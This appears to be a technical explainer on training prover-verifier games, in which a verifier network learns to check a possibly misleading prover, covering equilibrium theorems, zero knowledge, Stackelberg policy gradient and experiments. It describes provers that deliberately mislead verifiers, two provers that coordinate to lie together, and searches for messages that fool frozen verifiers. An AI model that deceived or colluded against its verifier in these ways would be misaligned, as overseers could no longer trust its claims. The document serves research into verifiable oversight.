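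The paper's version is about pairs, so it also gives the prover a tolerance. The intended prover in a valid pair may not try to mislead the verifier, as with Parity in the four-input game, and such a prover is not an exact best response. Hammond and Adam-Day set the prover's tolerance to 1 minus the lowest verifier loss in any valid system. They set the verifier's tolerance to 1 minus the lowest loss that the verifier can guarantee when the prover may use any response within the prover's tolerance.

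These definitions cause a problem when a prover can be unhelpful on purpose. Suppose the graph protocol, run once, is the only verifier available, and the prover always names one of the two graphs. The errors are 0 and 1/2, so the prover's tolerance is 1/2. A prover that deliberately names the wrong graph half the time when the graphs are not isomorphic raises its loss by exactly 1/2, which is within its tolerance. Against this prover, the verifier's loss is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so the verifier's tolerance is 0. The proof requires the verifier's loss to be strictly within that tolerance of the best possible loss, which is impossible when the tolerance is 0. The game therefore has no approximate equilibrium of the required kind, even though the protocol is valid.

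The paper's argument that every valid system is an equilibrium also has a gap, because it addresses only whether the prover could gain by deviating, not whether the verifier could. Requiring an exact best response from the prover, as in the proof above, avoids both problems. The result is then about verifiers, which is not much of a loss, because Hammond and Adam-Day themselves note that validity can be viewed as a property of the verifier.

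In either version, the tolerance is the distance between the best achievable total error and 1, so a verifier is an approximate equilibrium exactly when its total error is below 1. A verifier with a total error of 0.99 counts even if another verifier could achieve 0.01. If the best achievable total is 0.99, the tolerance is only 0.01. Someone training a verifier doesn't know the best achievable total and so can't calculate the tolerance in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the more usual approach, in which the tolerance is a free parameter *α*, and their guarantee of correct answers allows for it.

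So the "if and only if" adds very little to the definition of validity. The theorem is useful because step 2 shows that the verifier's loss against a best-responding prover is exactly the total error. One number then measures both how well the verifier does with the most helpful prover and how well it resists the most misleading one. Reducing that number always improves the proof system, and the exact optimum is valid whenever any valid system exists. This holds for verifiers that use randomness and make errors, so with an unbounded prover and an efficient verifier, the game covers all of PSPACE, not only NP.

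The identity also gives a simple test, because a verifier whose worst-case loss is below 1 is part of a valid system. Average loss can't be used this way, since the lax verifier's average error was only 0.01. But if the prover used to measure the worst-case loss is weaker than a best response, or if the data set misses the worst claims, the measured loss can be below 1 while the true loss is above it. Hammond and Adam-Day's conference slides describe these equilibria as challenging to reach for the same two reasons, that they are Stackelberg equilibria and that the losses are worst-case. Under some conditions a low average does guarantee a low maximum. When those conditions fail, an adversary that chooses the inputs can be used in place of the maximum.

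### Two provers

A verifier can often learn more from two provers than from one if they cannot communicate during the exchange, because it can compare their answers. Hammond and Adam-Day give both provers the same loss and let them agree on a plan beforehand, including a shared source of random numbers. If the provers are unbounded and the verifier is efficient, adding the second prover expands the class of claims the verifier can check from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes claims whose written proofs are exponentially long.

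Theorem 11 extends the equivalence to this game. The soundness error now has to cover every joint plan, and checking the provers one at a time would miss some of these. Suppose a program crashes on an empty list. The verifier asks each prover separately what happens on that input, and accepts the program only if both answer that it runs correctly. If both provers plan to admit the crash, neither gains by lying alone, because the verifier rejects when their answers differ, but it accepts if they both lie.

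Hammond and Adam-Day call their solution a correlated equilibrium, in which players coordinate through a shared signal and none gains by departing from the plan. The two truthful provers also satisfy that definition. The proof uses the stronger condition that the provers choose their joint plan as a single player would. Under that condition, the argument for one prover and its tolerances also apply to two.

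### Zero knowledge

The owner of a strong model might want it to prove claims without revealing anything else, for example to stop others from copying the model by questioning it. A proof system is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns only whether the claim is true. The graph protocol is not zero-knowledge against a dishonest verifier. Such a verifier could send a third graph it found elsewhere, instead of a shuffled copy of one of the two graphs, and learn from the prover's answer which of the two the third graph matches.

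Hammond and Adam-Day add two players to capture this. One is a dishonest verifier that tries to extract knowledge from the prover. The other is a simulator, which knows whether the claim is true but never talks to the prover, and tries to produce the same conversations. The leak is the largest distance, over all inputs, between the real and simulated conversations:

*D* = maxₓ ½ Σₘ |*P*(*m* in the real exchange) − *P*(*m* from the simulator)|

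Here *m* ranges over whole conversations. If *D* is 0, the simulator alone could have produced everything the dishonest verifier learned. The dishonest verifier tries to make *D* large, and the simulator and prover try to make it small.

The prover has to treat reducing the leak as a secondary aim, because always sending the same message would bring the leak to 0 but prove nothing. So it first minimises its original loss, and uses *D* only to choose among the strategies that minimise it.

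In this game, the honest verifier commits first and the prover second, and the dishonest verifier and the simulator respond to both. The last two have exactly opposed losses, so a Nash equilibrium between them is enough and their order doesn't matter. By Theorem 12, any such approximate equilibrium is a valid proof system with the smallest leak possible for a valid system for the problem. Unlike Theorems 8 and 11, this result holds in one direction only, so a valid zero-knowledge system need not be an equilibrium. Because *D* includes false claims as well as true ones, the theorem's condition is also stricter than the usual definition of zero knowledge, which limits the leak only on true claims.

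## What ordinary gradient descent finds instead

Hammond and Adam-Day's theorem turns the search for a proof system into a search for a verifier-leading equilibrium. Simultaneous gradient descent is the obvious way to look for one, but it often stops somewhere else. A game with one weight per player shows why. The verifier leads and chooses a number *v*, the prover follows and chooses a number *p*, and their losses are

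*L*ᵛ = ½(*v* − 1)² + *pv*

*L*ᵖ = ½(*p* − *v*)²

### The missing derivative

If each player treats the other's number as fixed, the slopes of their losses are

∂*L*ᵛ/∂*v* = *v* − 1 + *p*

∂*L*ᵖ/∂*p* = *p* − *v*

Simultaneous descent stops where both slopes are 0, at *v* = *p* = 1/2. The verifier's loss there is 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375.

When the verifier leads, the prover responds with *p* = *v*. The verifier's loss is then ½(*v* − 1)² + *v*², which reaches its minimum of 0.333 at *v* = 1/3.

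The two results differ because of one derivative. A change in *v* affects the verifier's loss directly, and it also affects it through the prover's reaction:

d*L*ᵛ/d*v* = ∂*L*ᵛ/∂*v* + (∂*L*ᵛ/∂*p*)(d*p*/d*v*) = (*v* − 1 + *p*) + *v* · 1

The final *v* · 1 is the response term, which simultaneous descent omits and Stackelberg policy gradient includes. At *v* = *p* = 1/2 this term is 1/2, so the slope of the verifier's loss is 1/2 when the prover's response is counted, but simultaneous descent computes it as 0. If the verifier lowers *v* to 0.4 while *p* stays at 0.5, its loss rises to 0.38. When the prover responds by lowering *p* to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.34.

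Ordinary gradient descent would also leave the Stackelberg point if it started there. At *v* = *p* = 1/3, the slope of the verifier's loss in *v* with *p* fixed is −1/3, so the verifier raises *v*, just as the row player in the 2-by-2 game would abandon its commitment to Down.

A faster prover doesn't fix this. If the prover reaches its best response before every verifier step, *p* equals *v* throughout and the verifier's slope is 2*v* − 1, which is still 0 at *v* = 1/2.

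The verifier's advantage from leading extends beyond this example. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) restates a known result that the leader's loss in a Stackelberg equilibrium is no higher than in any Nash equilibrium, as long as the follower has exactly one best response to each commitment.

### When the response term is zero

The response term vanishes in some games, such as those where the prover's loss is exactly the negative of the verifier's. At a smooth best response, a small change in *p* has no first-order effect on the prover's loss, and therefore none on the verifier's. The verifier can then use its ordinary gradient, as long as the prover learns fast enough to stay close to its best response.

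Prover-verifier games almost fit this case. In Hammond and Adam-Day's game, the prover's loss is the difference between the worst errors on true and false claims, and the verifier's loss is their sum. If separate weights controlled the prover's behaviour on true and false claims, each error would be flat at the prover's best response, and the response term would be 0. But with shared weights, a small change could raise both errors by the same amount, which would leave the prover's loss unchanged and raise the verifier's by twice that amount. The response term therefore matters when the prover can't adjust its behaviour on true and false claims independently, as with the mild and pushy settings.

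An error-free proof system avoids the problem. It is also a Nash equilibrium, so ordinary descent can stay there if it arrives.

### Cycling

When the players' losses are opposed, descent may not settle at all. If we keep only the *pv* term from the scalar game, so that the verifier loses *pv* and the prover loses −*pv*, the only equilibrium is *v* = *p* = 0. With a step size of 0.1, one round of simultaneous descent is

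*v* ← *v* − 0.1*p*

*p* ← *p* + 0.1*v*

Each round multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01. Players that start at *v* = 1 and *p* = 0 spiral outwards and are 1.64 away after 100 rounds. If they take turns, with the prover using the verifier's new value, the distance stops growing but they still circle the equilibrium. The original scalar game avoids this because its squared terms pull the players inwards.

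In prover-verifier training, a cycle might begin when the prover finds a misleading argument. The verifier learns to reject it, the prover moves to another, and the verifier gradually forgets the first.

Fiez and colleagues saw cycling in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it. Adding the response term to the leader's gradient stopped the cycling, and training often reached a good solution quickly at learning rates that could make simultaneous descent cycle.

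### Ties among the prover's best responses

The response term is valid only if a small change in the verifier causes a small change in the prover. This fails if the prover is indifferent between two very different strategies. For example, if we keep the verifier's loss in the scalar game but change the prover's to (½ − *v*)*p*, with *p* between 0 and 1, the prover's best response is *p* = 0 when *v* is below ½ and *p* = 1 when *v* is above it. At exactly ½, every *p* is equally good.

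The verifier's loss falls towards 0.125 as *v* rises towards 1/2, then jumps to 0.625 just above 1/2. The verifier should therefore commit to a value slightly below 1/2, such as 0.49, where its loss is 0.13. Simultaneous descent instead settles at *v* = *p* = 1/2, where the verifier's loss is again 0.375.

Adding the response term doesn't help here, because the best response is constant on each side of 1/2, which makes the term 0. Below 1/2 the verifier's slope is *v* − 1, which is negative, so descent increases *v* past 1/2.

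If the prover broke ties in the verifier's favour, *v* = 1/2 would be optimal. If it breaks them against the verifier, there are only approximate solutions, as in the 2-by-2 game.

A bilevel problem is an optimisation problem with another one inside it, such as a leader's problem that depends on a follower's best response. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) show in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* that even if both losses are polynomials and the follower's loss is convex (so every local minimum is global), the leader's loss can jump any number of times as the leader's commitment varies, which makes it unsuited to gradient methods.

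Such ties can also occur with Hammond and Adam-Day's losses. The prover's loss is 0 whether its strategy has worst errors of 0.3 and 0.3 or 0.9 and 0.9, but the verifier's loss is 0.6 in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

### A maximum ignores almost every input

The gradient of a maximum is the gradient at the input where the loss is largest, whereas the gradient of an average combines information from every input. With Hammond and Adam-Day's losses, each update uses one true claim and one false claim. The networks have to process all the claims in a batch of 2,000 to find the worst of each, and the other 1,998 contribute nothing to the gradient.

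The batch may not contain the worst claim either. If that claim is one of 100,000 in the data set, it appears in only 2% of random batches of 2,000. In the other batches, the verifier trains on an easier claim, and the measured maximum loss is too low.

Gradient descent also zigzags when it minimizes a maximum. In the scalar game with *p* fixed at 0, the verifier's loss is ½(*v* − 1)². If a second input has a loss of ½(*v* + 1)², the maximum of the two is lowest at *v* = 0. From *v* = 0.05, the second input has the larger loss, and a step of size 0.1 moves *v* to −0.055. The first input then has the larger loss, and the next step moves *v* back to 0.0505. The step size has to shrink for *v* to settle at 0. This isn't necessary when minimizing the average of the losses, because its slope is *v*, so the steps get smaller as *v* approaches 0.

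Even the selected input may provide very little gradient. Suppose the verifier's error probability *e* comes from a sigmoid, which turns the network's output score into a probability. The slope of *e* with respect to the score is *e*(1 − *e*), which is 0.25 when *e* is 0.5 but only 0.001 when *e* is 0.999. The verifier therefore learns very slowly from claims on which it is confidently wrong. The log-loss used by Anil and colleagues has a slope of *e*, which is near zero only when the verifier is confidently right. But the sum of the log-losses on the worst true and false claims is a different objective from the total error in the theorem.

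### Noise from sampled messages

A prover that writes text samples each word from a probability distribution. Gradients can't pass directly through this random choice, so training has to estimate the gradients from samples.

Suppose that in the scalar game the prover sends a message *m*, which is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and that the verifier sees only *m*. The verifier then estimates the slope as *v* − 1 + *m*. At *v* = *p* = 1/2 the true slope is 0, but each message gives an estimate of either −1/2 or +1/2. Averaging 100 messages reduces the typical error to 0.05.

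The prover's gradient is harder to estimate, because the prover has to find out which messages work better. REINFORCE, a standard method, makes each sampled message more likely in proportion to its reward. Suppose message 1 earns 11 and message 0 earns 10, and the prover sends message 1 with probability *p* = 1/2. The expected reward rises by 1 for each unit of *p*, but REINFORCE estimates this slope as 22 when the prover sends 1 and −20 when it sends 0. These estimates average to the correct value of 1, but each is far from it. Subtracting 10.5 from both rewards makes both estimates 1.

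In practice nobody knows the right number to subtract. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* uses a version called REINFORCE leave-one-out, which samples several messages for each problem and subtracts from each one's reward the average reward of the others. This reduces the noise but requires generating and scoring more text for every update.

### One optimisation inside another

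Calculating the verifier's loss exactly would require finding the prover's best response after every verifier update. If the verifier needs 10,000 updates and the prover needs 1,000 to adapt to each one, the prover needs 10 million updates in total. An adversary that chooses the inputs would add a third level of nested optimization.

A common shortcut is to alternate training. In each round of the decoupled game, the networks that write the messages train first, then the verifier. All of them restart from their original weights every round, so they learn from scratch against the latest opponent. But the verifier still minimises its loss on messages from networks that stay fixed while it trains, so its gradient has no response term.

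Stopping the prover's training early can also leave the verifier with a much higher loss. In the scalar game with ties, a verifier at *v* = 0.49 loses 0.13 if the prover plays its best response of *p* = 0. If the prover plays *p* = 1 instead, its own loss is only 0.01 higher, but the verifier loses 0.62. *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem* (2022) describes a related problem for followers with nonlinear constraints. If the follower violates its constraints by even an arbitrarily small amount, the calculated solution can be arbitrarily far from the true one, even when the follower has only one best response.

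No general method is likely to avoid these difficulties. Bolte and colleagues prove that deciding whether the leader in a polynomial bilevel problem can get its loss below a given number is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, where Σ₂ᵖ is the complexity class one level above NP. A typical NP problem is to decide whether some subset of a list of numbers adds up to a given total. A typical Σ₂ᵖ problem is to decide whether there is a choice that works against every possible reply.

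The proof uses a problem of this second kind, in which the task is to decide whether a given range contains a total that no subset of a list adds up to. For the list 3, 5, 6 and the range 8 to 11, the answer is yes, because no subset adds up to 10. In the bilevel version, the leader picks the total and the follower looks for a subset that adds up to it. The question of whether some verifier can resist every prover has the same form.

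This result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular training game is hard. The proof also assumes that the follower's loss is not convex, which is normal for neural networks, and that ties break in the leader's favour, which is the opposite of Hammond and Adam-Day's rule.

Easier followers make the problem more manageable, but only up to a point:

- **Strongly convex.** The follower's loss curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola, as in the original scalar game. *Lower Complexity Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (2025) constructs a problem of this type on which a broad class of gradient methods needs at least on the order of *κ*^(3/2)/*ε*² gradient evaluations. Here *ε* is the slope at which the method may stop, and *κ* measures how unevenly the follower's loss curves.
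- **Convex only.** Chen (2023), in *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization*, shows that even finding a point where the leader's loss is flat can be intractable for such methods. The problem becomes tractable again if the follower's slope is always steep when its loss is well above the minimum.
- **Not convex.** *Improved KKT Complexity for First-Order Bilevel Optimization under Weak Lower-Level Convexity* (2026) says that much less is known here, even when the follower's loss is only mildly non-convex.

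### A game where simultaneous descent works

Anil and colleagues prove that simultaneous descent can find a good protocol in a game called the binary erasure channel, a larger version of their three-message game. The prover may never send message 1 on input 0 or message 0 on input 1. It can send any of the other messages, called erasure tokens, on either input. Since these tokens all work the same way, the proof treats them as a single message, 2.

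Let *a* be the probability that the prover sends 1 on input 1, and *b* the probability that it sends 0 on input 0. The proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, so it always has time to adapt. It also adds entropy regularisation of strength *λ*, which stops the verifier from becoming completely certain. The verifier's probabilities of accepting messages 1, 0 and 2 are then

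*q*₁ = (1 + *λ*)/(1 + 2*λ*)

*q*₀ = *λ*/(1 + 2*λ*)

*q*₂ = (*f* + *λ*)/(1 + 2*λ*), where *f* = (1 − *a*)/(2 − *a* − *b*)

Here *f* is the share of erasure tokens that come from input 1. If the two inputs are equally likely, the prover's loss, added over both, is

*L*ᵖ = −*a* log *q*₁ − *b* log *q*₀ − (2 − *a* − *b*) log *q*₂

A prover in simultaneous descent treats the three *q* values as fixed, while a prover that leads also counts how they will change. With *λ* = 0.05, *a* = *b* = 0.5 and natural logarithms, the slopes of its loss are:

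| | Slope in *a* | Slope in *b* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Verifier treated as fixed** | −0.65 | 2.40 |
| **Verifier's reaction counted** | 0.26 | 1.49 |

Descent moves against the slope, so a prover that treats the verifier as fixed raises *a* and lowers *b*. According to Theorem 4, this continues until the prover always sends 1 on input 1 and the verifier accepts almost only that message. With *λ* = 0.05, the verifier is then wrong with probability 0.045 on each input, so the total error is 0.09 and the system is valid.

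A prover that leads lowers both *a* and *b*. By Theorem 5, it ends up sending only erasure tokens, which is the flood-the-zone failure. The more often it sends 1 on input 1, the more an erasure token suggests input 0, and the less the verifier accepts erasure tokens. The response term includes this drop in acceptance. Only the slope in *a* changes sign between the two sets of gradients, although Anil and colleagues call them exactly opposite.

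So leaving out the response term helps here, because the missing term belongs to the prover. The result also shows that learning speed alone doesn't determine who leads. Methods for finding Stackelberg equilibria make the follower learn faster. In Theorem 4 the verifier learns faster, which would make the prover the leader, but training avoids the prover-leading outcome because the prover's gradient ignores the verifier's reaction.

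The theorem depends heavily on the rule that messages 0 and 1 cannot be faked. At the start of training, the prover sends every permitted message some of the time, so message 1 is already reliable evidence. A language model, by contrast, can write any argument for any claim, true or false.

### Two experiments with a frozen verifier

Anil and colleagues also trained neural networks on this game and on an image task. They left out the response term and updated the networks in turn with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

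High accuracy during training could be misleading, because the verifier might have learned a quirk of its prover instead of checking the evidence. So the researchers froze the verifier and attacked it by training the prover for another 500 steps and, separately, by optimising the messages directly to get the verifier to accept. For comparison, they trained other verifiers with a cooperative prover, which always argued for the correct answer, and tested them the same way.

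The first experiment used the binary erasure channel with 16 message tokens. Both networks were small, and the verifier made five updates for every prover update. The researchers used the straight-through Gumbel-softmax method to pass gradients through the choice of token. This method sends a discrete token forwards but calculates the gradient as if the choice were continuous. The verifier learned the intended protocol after about 400 iterations.

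In the second experiment, FindThePlus, each input was a 10×10 image of red and blue pixels containing one 3×3 plus sign. The prover argued that the plus was blue. (One passage in the paper gives the positive label to red, but its figures use blue.) The verifier could look at only parts of the image, but the prover's message, a list of 32 numbers, could guide it to the plus.

This task needed more help to train:

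- **Pretraining.** The prover first spent 100 steps learning to classify the images itself, reaching about 80% accuracy. Its early messages were then likely to contain something useful, so the verifier was less likely to ignore them. Pretraining it to convergence made the results worse.
- **Changing step counts.** Each network began with one update per turn. Whenever the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75% for 20 turns, the prover got an extra update, up to 15. Late in training the prover was therefore the faster learner, as a follower should be.

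Anil and colleagues say that such heuristics made training faster and more consistent but were not essential.

The frozen verifiers scored as follows:

| | Recall, game | Recall, cooperative | Precision, game | Precision, cooperative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Erasure channel, prover trained further** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| **Erasure channel, messages optimised** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
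| **FindThePlus, prover trained further** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| **FindThePlus, messages optimised** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.0 |

Recall is the share of true claims that the verifier accepts. Precision is normally the share of accepted claims that are true, but a verifier that accepts every true claim cannot have a precision of 0. The paper also calls its precision figures specificity, which is the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. That definition fits a figure of 0, because the cooperatively trained verifiers accepted every false claim when someone tried to fool them.

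The images show that the game-trained prover had learned to send the location of the blue plus when there was one. Otherwise, it sent the location of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier looked there and rejected the claim.

The 0.99 is an average over images, so the verifier accepted about 1% of false claims. If the verifier always gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability, its error is 1 on each image where it accepted a false claim, and the system is not valid in the worst-case sense. The attacks also used gradient-based searches, and Anil and colleagues acknowledge that there may be convincing false messages that are hard to find.

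The reported scores also look better than those of a typical run because of how they were selected. In the erasure channel, training continued until the frozen verifier had perfect scores. In FindThePlus, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, so the reported checkpoint is the one that did best against optimised messages, from the best of four random seeds. The image results therefore show that alternating descent can reach a robust protocol, but not how often it does or whether it stays there.

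## Stackelberg policy gradient: counting the prover's reaction

Stackelberg policy gradient restores the missing response term to the verifier's update. It estimates how the prover's best response would move if the verifier's weights changed slightly. It can compute this estimate from the slopes and curvature of the prover's loss near its best response, which avoids the infeasible task of retraining the prover for every possible change.

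### Deriving the response term

Let *p*\*(*v*) be the prover's best response to *v*. If the prover's loss is smooth, its slope at the best response is 0:

∇ₚ*L*ᵖ(*v*, *p*\*(*v*)) = 0

This is true for every *v*, so the left-hand side stays at 0 when *v* changes. A small change d*v* affects it directly and also through the resulting movement d*p* of the best response. The two effects have to cancel:

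*C* d*v* + *H* d*p* = 0

Here *H* is the Hessian of the prover's loss, a table of its second derivatives for every pair of prover weights, which measures how sharply the loss curves. *C* contains the cross derivatives, which measure how the prover's slopes change with the verifier's weights. If *H* has an inverse, the implicit function theorem guarantees that the best response moves smoothly, and d*p* = −*H*⁻¹*C* d*v*. The verifier's total gradient is therefore

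∇ᵥ*L*ᵛ − *C*ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇ₚ*L*ᵛ

In the scalar game, *H* = 1, *C* = −1 and ∇ₚ*L*ᵛ = *v*, so the formula gives a response term of *v*, as before. With *p* = *v*, the total slope is 3*v* − 1, which is 0 at the Stackelberg equilibrium.

With separate step sizes for the two players, the full update is

*v* ← *v* − *α*ᵥ(∇ᵥ*L*ᵛ − *C*ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇ₚ*L*ᵛ)

*p* ← *p* − *α*ₚ∇ₚ*L*ᵖ

Hammond and Adam-Day propose this update for prover-verifier games and credit it to Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff's *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2020). Their printed formula omits the brackets around the verifier's two terms, which reverses the sign of the response term and removes its step size. Starting from the equilibrium *v* = *p* = 1/3 with a step size of 0.1, the printed update moves the verifier to 0.7, when the correct update would leave it at 1/3.

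### Why the prover has to learn faster

The response term describes a prover that is already at its best response. A prover that learns by gradient descent always lags somewhat behind its best response, and the verifier can go wrong if the prover lags too far.

Suppose the verifier's loss is *p*² − ½*v*² and the prover's is again ½(*p* − *v*)². If the prover fully adjusts to *v*, then *p* = *v* and the verifier's loss is ½*v*², so the verifier should choose *v* = 0. The total slope of the verifier's loss, including the prover's reaction, is −*v* + 2*p*. If *v* is 0.1 and the prover is still near 0, this slope is negative and the verifier moves further away from 0. With a verifier step size of 0.1, the players spiral in to the equilibrium if the prover's step size is 0.2, but spiral outwards if it is 0.05.

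In their 2019 paper, Fiez and colleagues prove that the update converges to a local Stackelberg equilibrium, meaning one in which the players compare only nearby strategies. With the verifier as the leader, their conditions are roughly these:

- Both losses are smooth, and the gradient estimates are correct on average.
- Near the equilibrium, *H* has an inverse, and a prover facing a fixed verifier would descend to its best response.
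- A verifier following its total gradient against a prover that always kept up would descend to the equilibrium.
- Both step sizes shrink towards 0, but slowly enough that their sums are infinite, while the sums of their squares are finite.
- The verifier's step size shrinks faster, so that its ratio to the prover's tends to 0.
- The players start close enough to the equilibrium.

Under these conditions, the players reach the equilibrium with probability 1. The paper also bounds the probability that they stay within a given distance of it after some finite time.

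This is much weaker than a guarantee of finding a good verifier. There may be many local equilibria, and the theorem gives no way to tell which ones are valid proof systems or to start near one. When the players' losses are exactly opposed, every stable resting point of the update is a local Stackelberg equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues warn that in other games the players may settle at a point that isn't a local Stackelberg equilibrium, or cycle forever.

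They tested the method on von Stackelberg's problem of two firms choosing how much to produce. At step *k*, the leader's step size was 1/*k* and the follower's was 1/*k*^(2/3), so the follower's was 10 times the leader's after 1,000 steps and 100 times after a million. With ordinary gradient learning, the leader's output settled at 30.67 units and the follower's at 33.67, the Nash equilibrium. With the response term, the outputs settled at 46 and 26, the Stackelberg equilibrium. According to the model's formulas, this raises the leader's profit from about 940 to 1,058 and cuts the follower's from about 1,134 to 676.

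In the erasure-channel proof of Anil and colleagues, the verifier learns faster than the prover. Adding the response term to their training without also changing the learning speeds would risk the outward spiral.

### One round of training

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, use the name Stackelberg policy gradient for a version that estimates all these derivatives from sampled behaviour. For a prover and verifier that exchange text, one round would look like this:

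1. Freeze the verifier and give the prover several gradient steps on its own loss.
2. Sample new conversations, and use them to estimate ∇ᵥ*L*ᵛ and ∇ₚ*L*ᵛ.
3. Find the vector *x* that solves (*H* + *λI*)*x* = ∇ₚ*L*ᵛ. Here *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* is a positive number called the damping.
4. Calculate *C*ᵀ*x* by differentiating the single number *x* · ∇ₚ*L*ᵖ with respect to the verifier's weights.
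5. Move the verifier's weights by −*α*ᵥ(∇ᵥ*L*ᵛ − *C*ᵀ*x*).

Step 3 uses the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess for *x* in one new direction per iteration. Each iteration needs only the product of *H* with a vector. Software can calculate this product by differentiating the prover's gradient along that vector, without writing out *H*.

**Cross derivatives.** A conversation's probability is the product of the probabilities of the prover's words and the verifier's words. If *ℓ* is the prover's loss in one conversation, which depends only on the text and the final decision, then

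*C* = E[*ℓ* · ∇ₚ log *P*(prover's words) · ∇ᵥ log *P*(verifier's words)ᵀ]

An average over sampled conversations therefore estimates *C*, but very noisily. Suppose each player writes 100 words, and each word randomly adds +1 or −1 to that player's factor for some weight. An ordinary policy gradient has one such factor, typically about 10 in size. The cross derivative multiplies two of them, so the product is typically about 100 in size, and reaching the same noise level takes 100 times as many conversations.

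Inverting a noisy Hessian also introduces a bias. If the prover's true curvature is 1 but the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average of the inverses is 1.33. The verifier would then overestimate the prover's reaction by a third on average, even though the curvature estimate is unbiased.

**Damping.** Adding *λI* prevents division by a curvature close to 0, but it also makes the verifier underestimate the prover's reaction. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula*, show that a damping near 0 gives the full total gradient and a very large one gives the ordinary gradient. In the scalar game, damping moves the resting point to

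*v* = (1 + *λ*)/(3 + 2*λ*)

This is 1/3 without damping, 0.4 with *λ* = 1, and almost 1/2 with *λ* = 5,000. The *λ* needed for heavy damping depends on the curvature of the prover's loss, which varies between problems. Huang and colleagues point out that between these extremes the update resembles LOLA, an opponent-shaping method.

### The cost with a large prover

For a prover with 10 billion weights, the Hessian has 10²⁰ entries, which would take up 200 million terabytes at two bytes each. Hammond and Adam-Day call the inverse-Hessian calculation intractable for large provers, and Huang and colleagues warn that calculating the Hessian could be prohibitively slow.

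Conjugate gradient makes the calculation much more manageable. It needs about four extra vectors the size of the prover, or 160 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Yang and colleagues estimate that one Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as 1.5 gradients. Five iterations were enough for their networks, so the total was equivalent to about 7.5 gradient calculations.

For the large prover, the response term takes about as much compute as 10 prover gradients, including ∇ₚ*L*ᵛ and the product with *C*ᵀ. If the compute for a gradient is proportional to the size of the network, this is about 1,000 times as much as an ordinary verifier gradient takes. But if the prover also takes 10 ordinary steps per round, the response term only doubles the total compute for gradients. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it roughly doubled the training time, because simulating the games took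 longer than calculating gradients.

Five iterations may be far too few for a language model. If the prover's steepest curvature, after damping, is 10,000 times its flattest, the standard bound for conjugate gradient guarantees a hundredfold reduction in error after about 265 iterations. These would take about as much compute as 400 prover gradients. More damping reduces the number of iterations, but makes the verifier's update closer to ordinary gradient descent.

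Sampling could easily use more compute than any other step. A round that needed 100 times as many conversations to estimate *C* would take far more than one with some extra gradient calculations.

### Getting the response term from first derivatives

The Hessian-vector product can be estimated without second derivatives. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), which trains groups of agents to withstand small attacks, does this by finite differences. For the prover, this would mean moving its weights slightly along *x* and slightly the opposite way, calculating the gradient at both points, and dividing the difference between the gradients by the distance between the points. Each product takes two ordinary gradient calculations, but dividing by a short distance magnifies any noise in them.

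One can also avoid solving for *x* by training a second copy of the prover. The first copy minimises *L*ᵖ, and the second minimises *L*ᵖ + *εL*ᵛ for some small *ε*, so it is slightly more helpful to the verifier. The response term is then approximately

[∇ᵥ*L*ᵖ(*v*, second prover) − ∇ᵥ*L*ᵖ(*v*, first prover)]/*ε*

In the scalar game, the first prover plays *p* = *v* and the second plays *p* = *v* − *εv*. Since ∇ᵥ*L*ᵖ is *v* − *p*, the formula gives (*εv* − 0)/*ε* = *v*, exactly the response term. This method requires a second prover, and both provers must train precisely enough to reveal a difference of order *ε*.

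All these methods need access to the prover's weights, or at least its gradients. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. A developer training both networks would have this access, but someone using another company's model through an interface that returns only text would not.

### Tests on robots and simulated vehicles

Hammond and Adam-Day describe the update but trained their networks without it. Huang et al. and Yang et al. ran their experiments in robust control, where the leader is an agent learning a task and the follower is an adversary that makes the task harder.

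Huang and colleagues noticed that an adversary whose only aim is to make the agent fail may create an impossible task. They therefore gave the adversary a mixed objective:

*α* × (−agent's reward) + (1 − *α*) × (best reward achievable in this environment)

They approximated the second part by training another agent, called the oracle, in the same environment. With *α* = 0.5, the adversary earns reward for tasks that the agent fails but the oracle can do. Because the two players' objectives are no longer exactly opposed, the response term doesn't generally vanish at the adversary's best response.

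In their first task, a car had to merge onto a highway while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. A purely hostile adversary learned within about 20 iterations to block the lane, and the agent never learned to merge. With the mixed objective and Stackelberg policy gradient, the agent learned to cross into the far lane and avoid the other car. The two setups differed in both the objective and the learning method, so the comparison doesn't show how much the response term contributed.

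The second task was to land a simulated spacecraft whose controls responded up to 10 time steps late. Huang and colleagues again kept the mixed objective fixed and varied only the learning method. Stackelberg policy gradient trained more steadily and gave less variable results than either simple alternation or three adversary updates per agent update. This is better evidence for the response term, but it comes from five random seeds and networks with two hidden layers.

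Yang and colleagues added the response term to MADDPG, a method for training several agents at once, and called the result ST-MADDPG. In their first game, two carts connected by a spring each balanced a pole while trying to topple the other's. They trained four pairs with each method and had every first player face every second player 20 times, for 320 games. The first player's average score was 49.8 with MADDPG and 135 when it led with ST-MADDPG. When the researchers limited its force to 30% of its opponent's, it did much worse with MADDPG, but leading raised its average score to 4.57, close to even.

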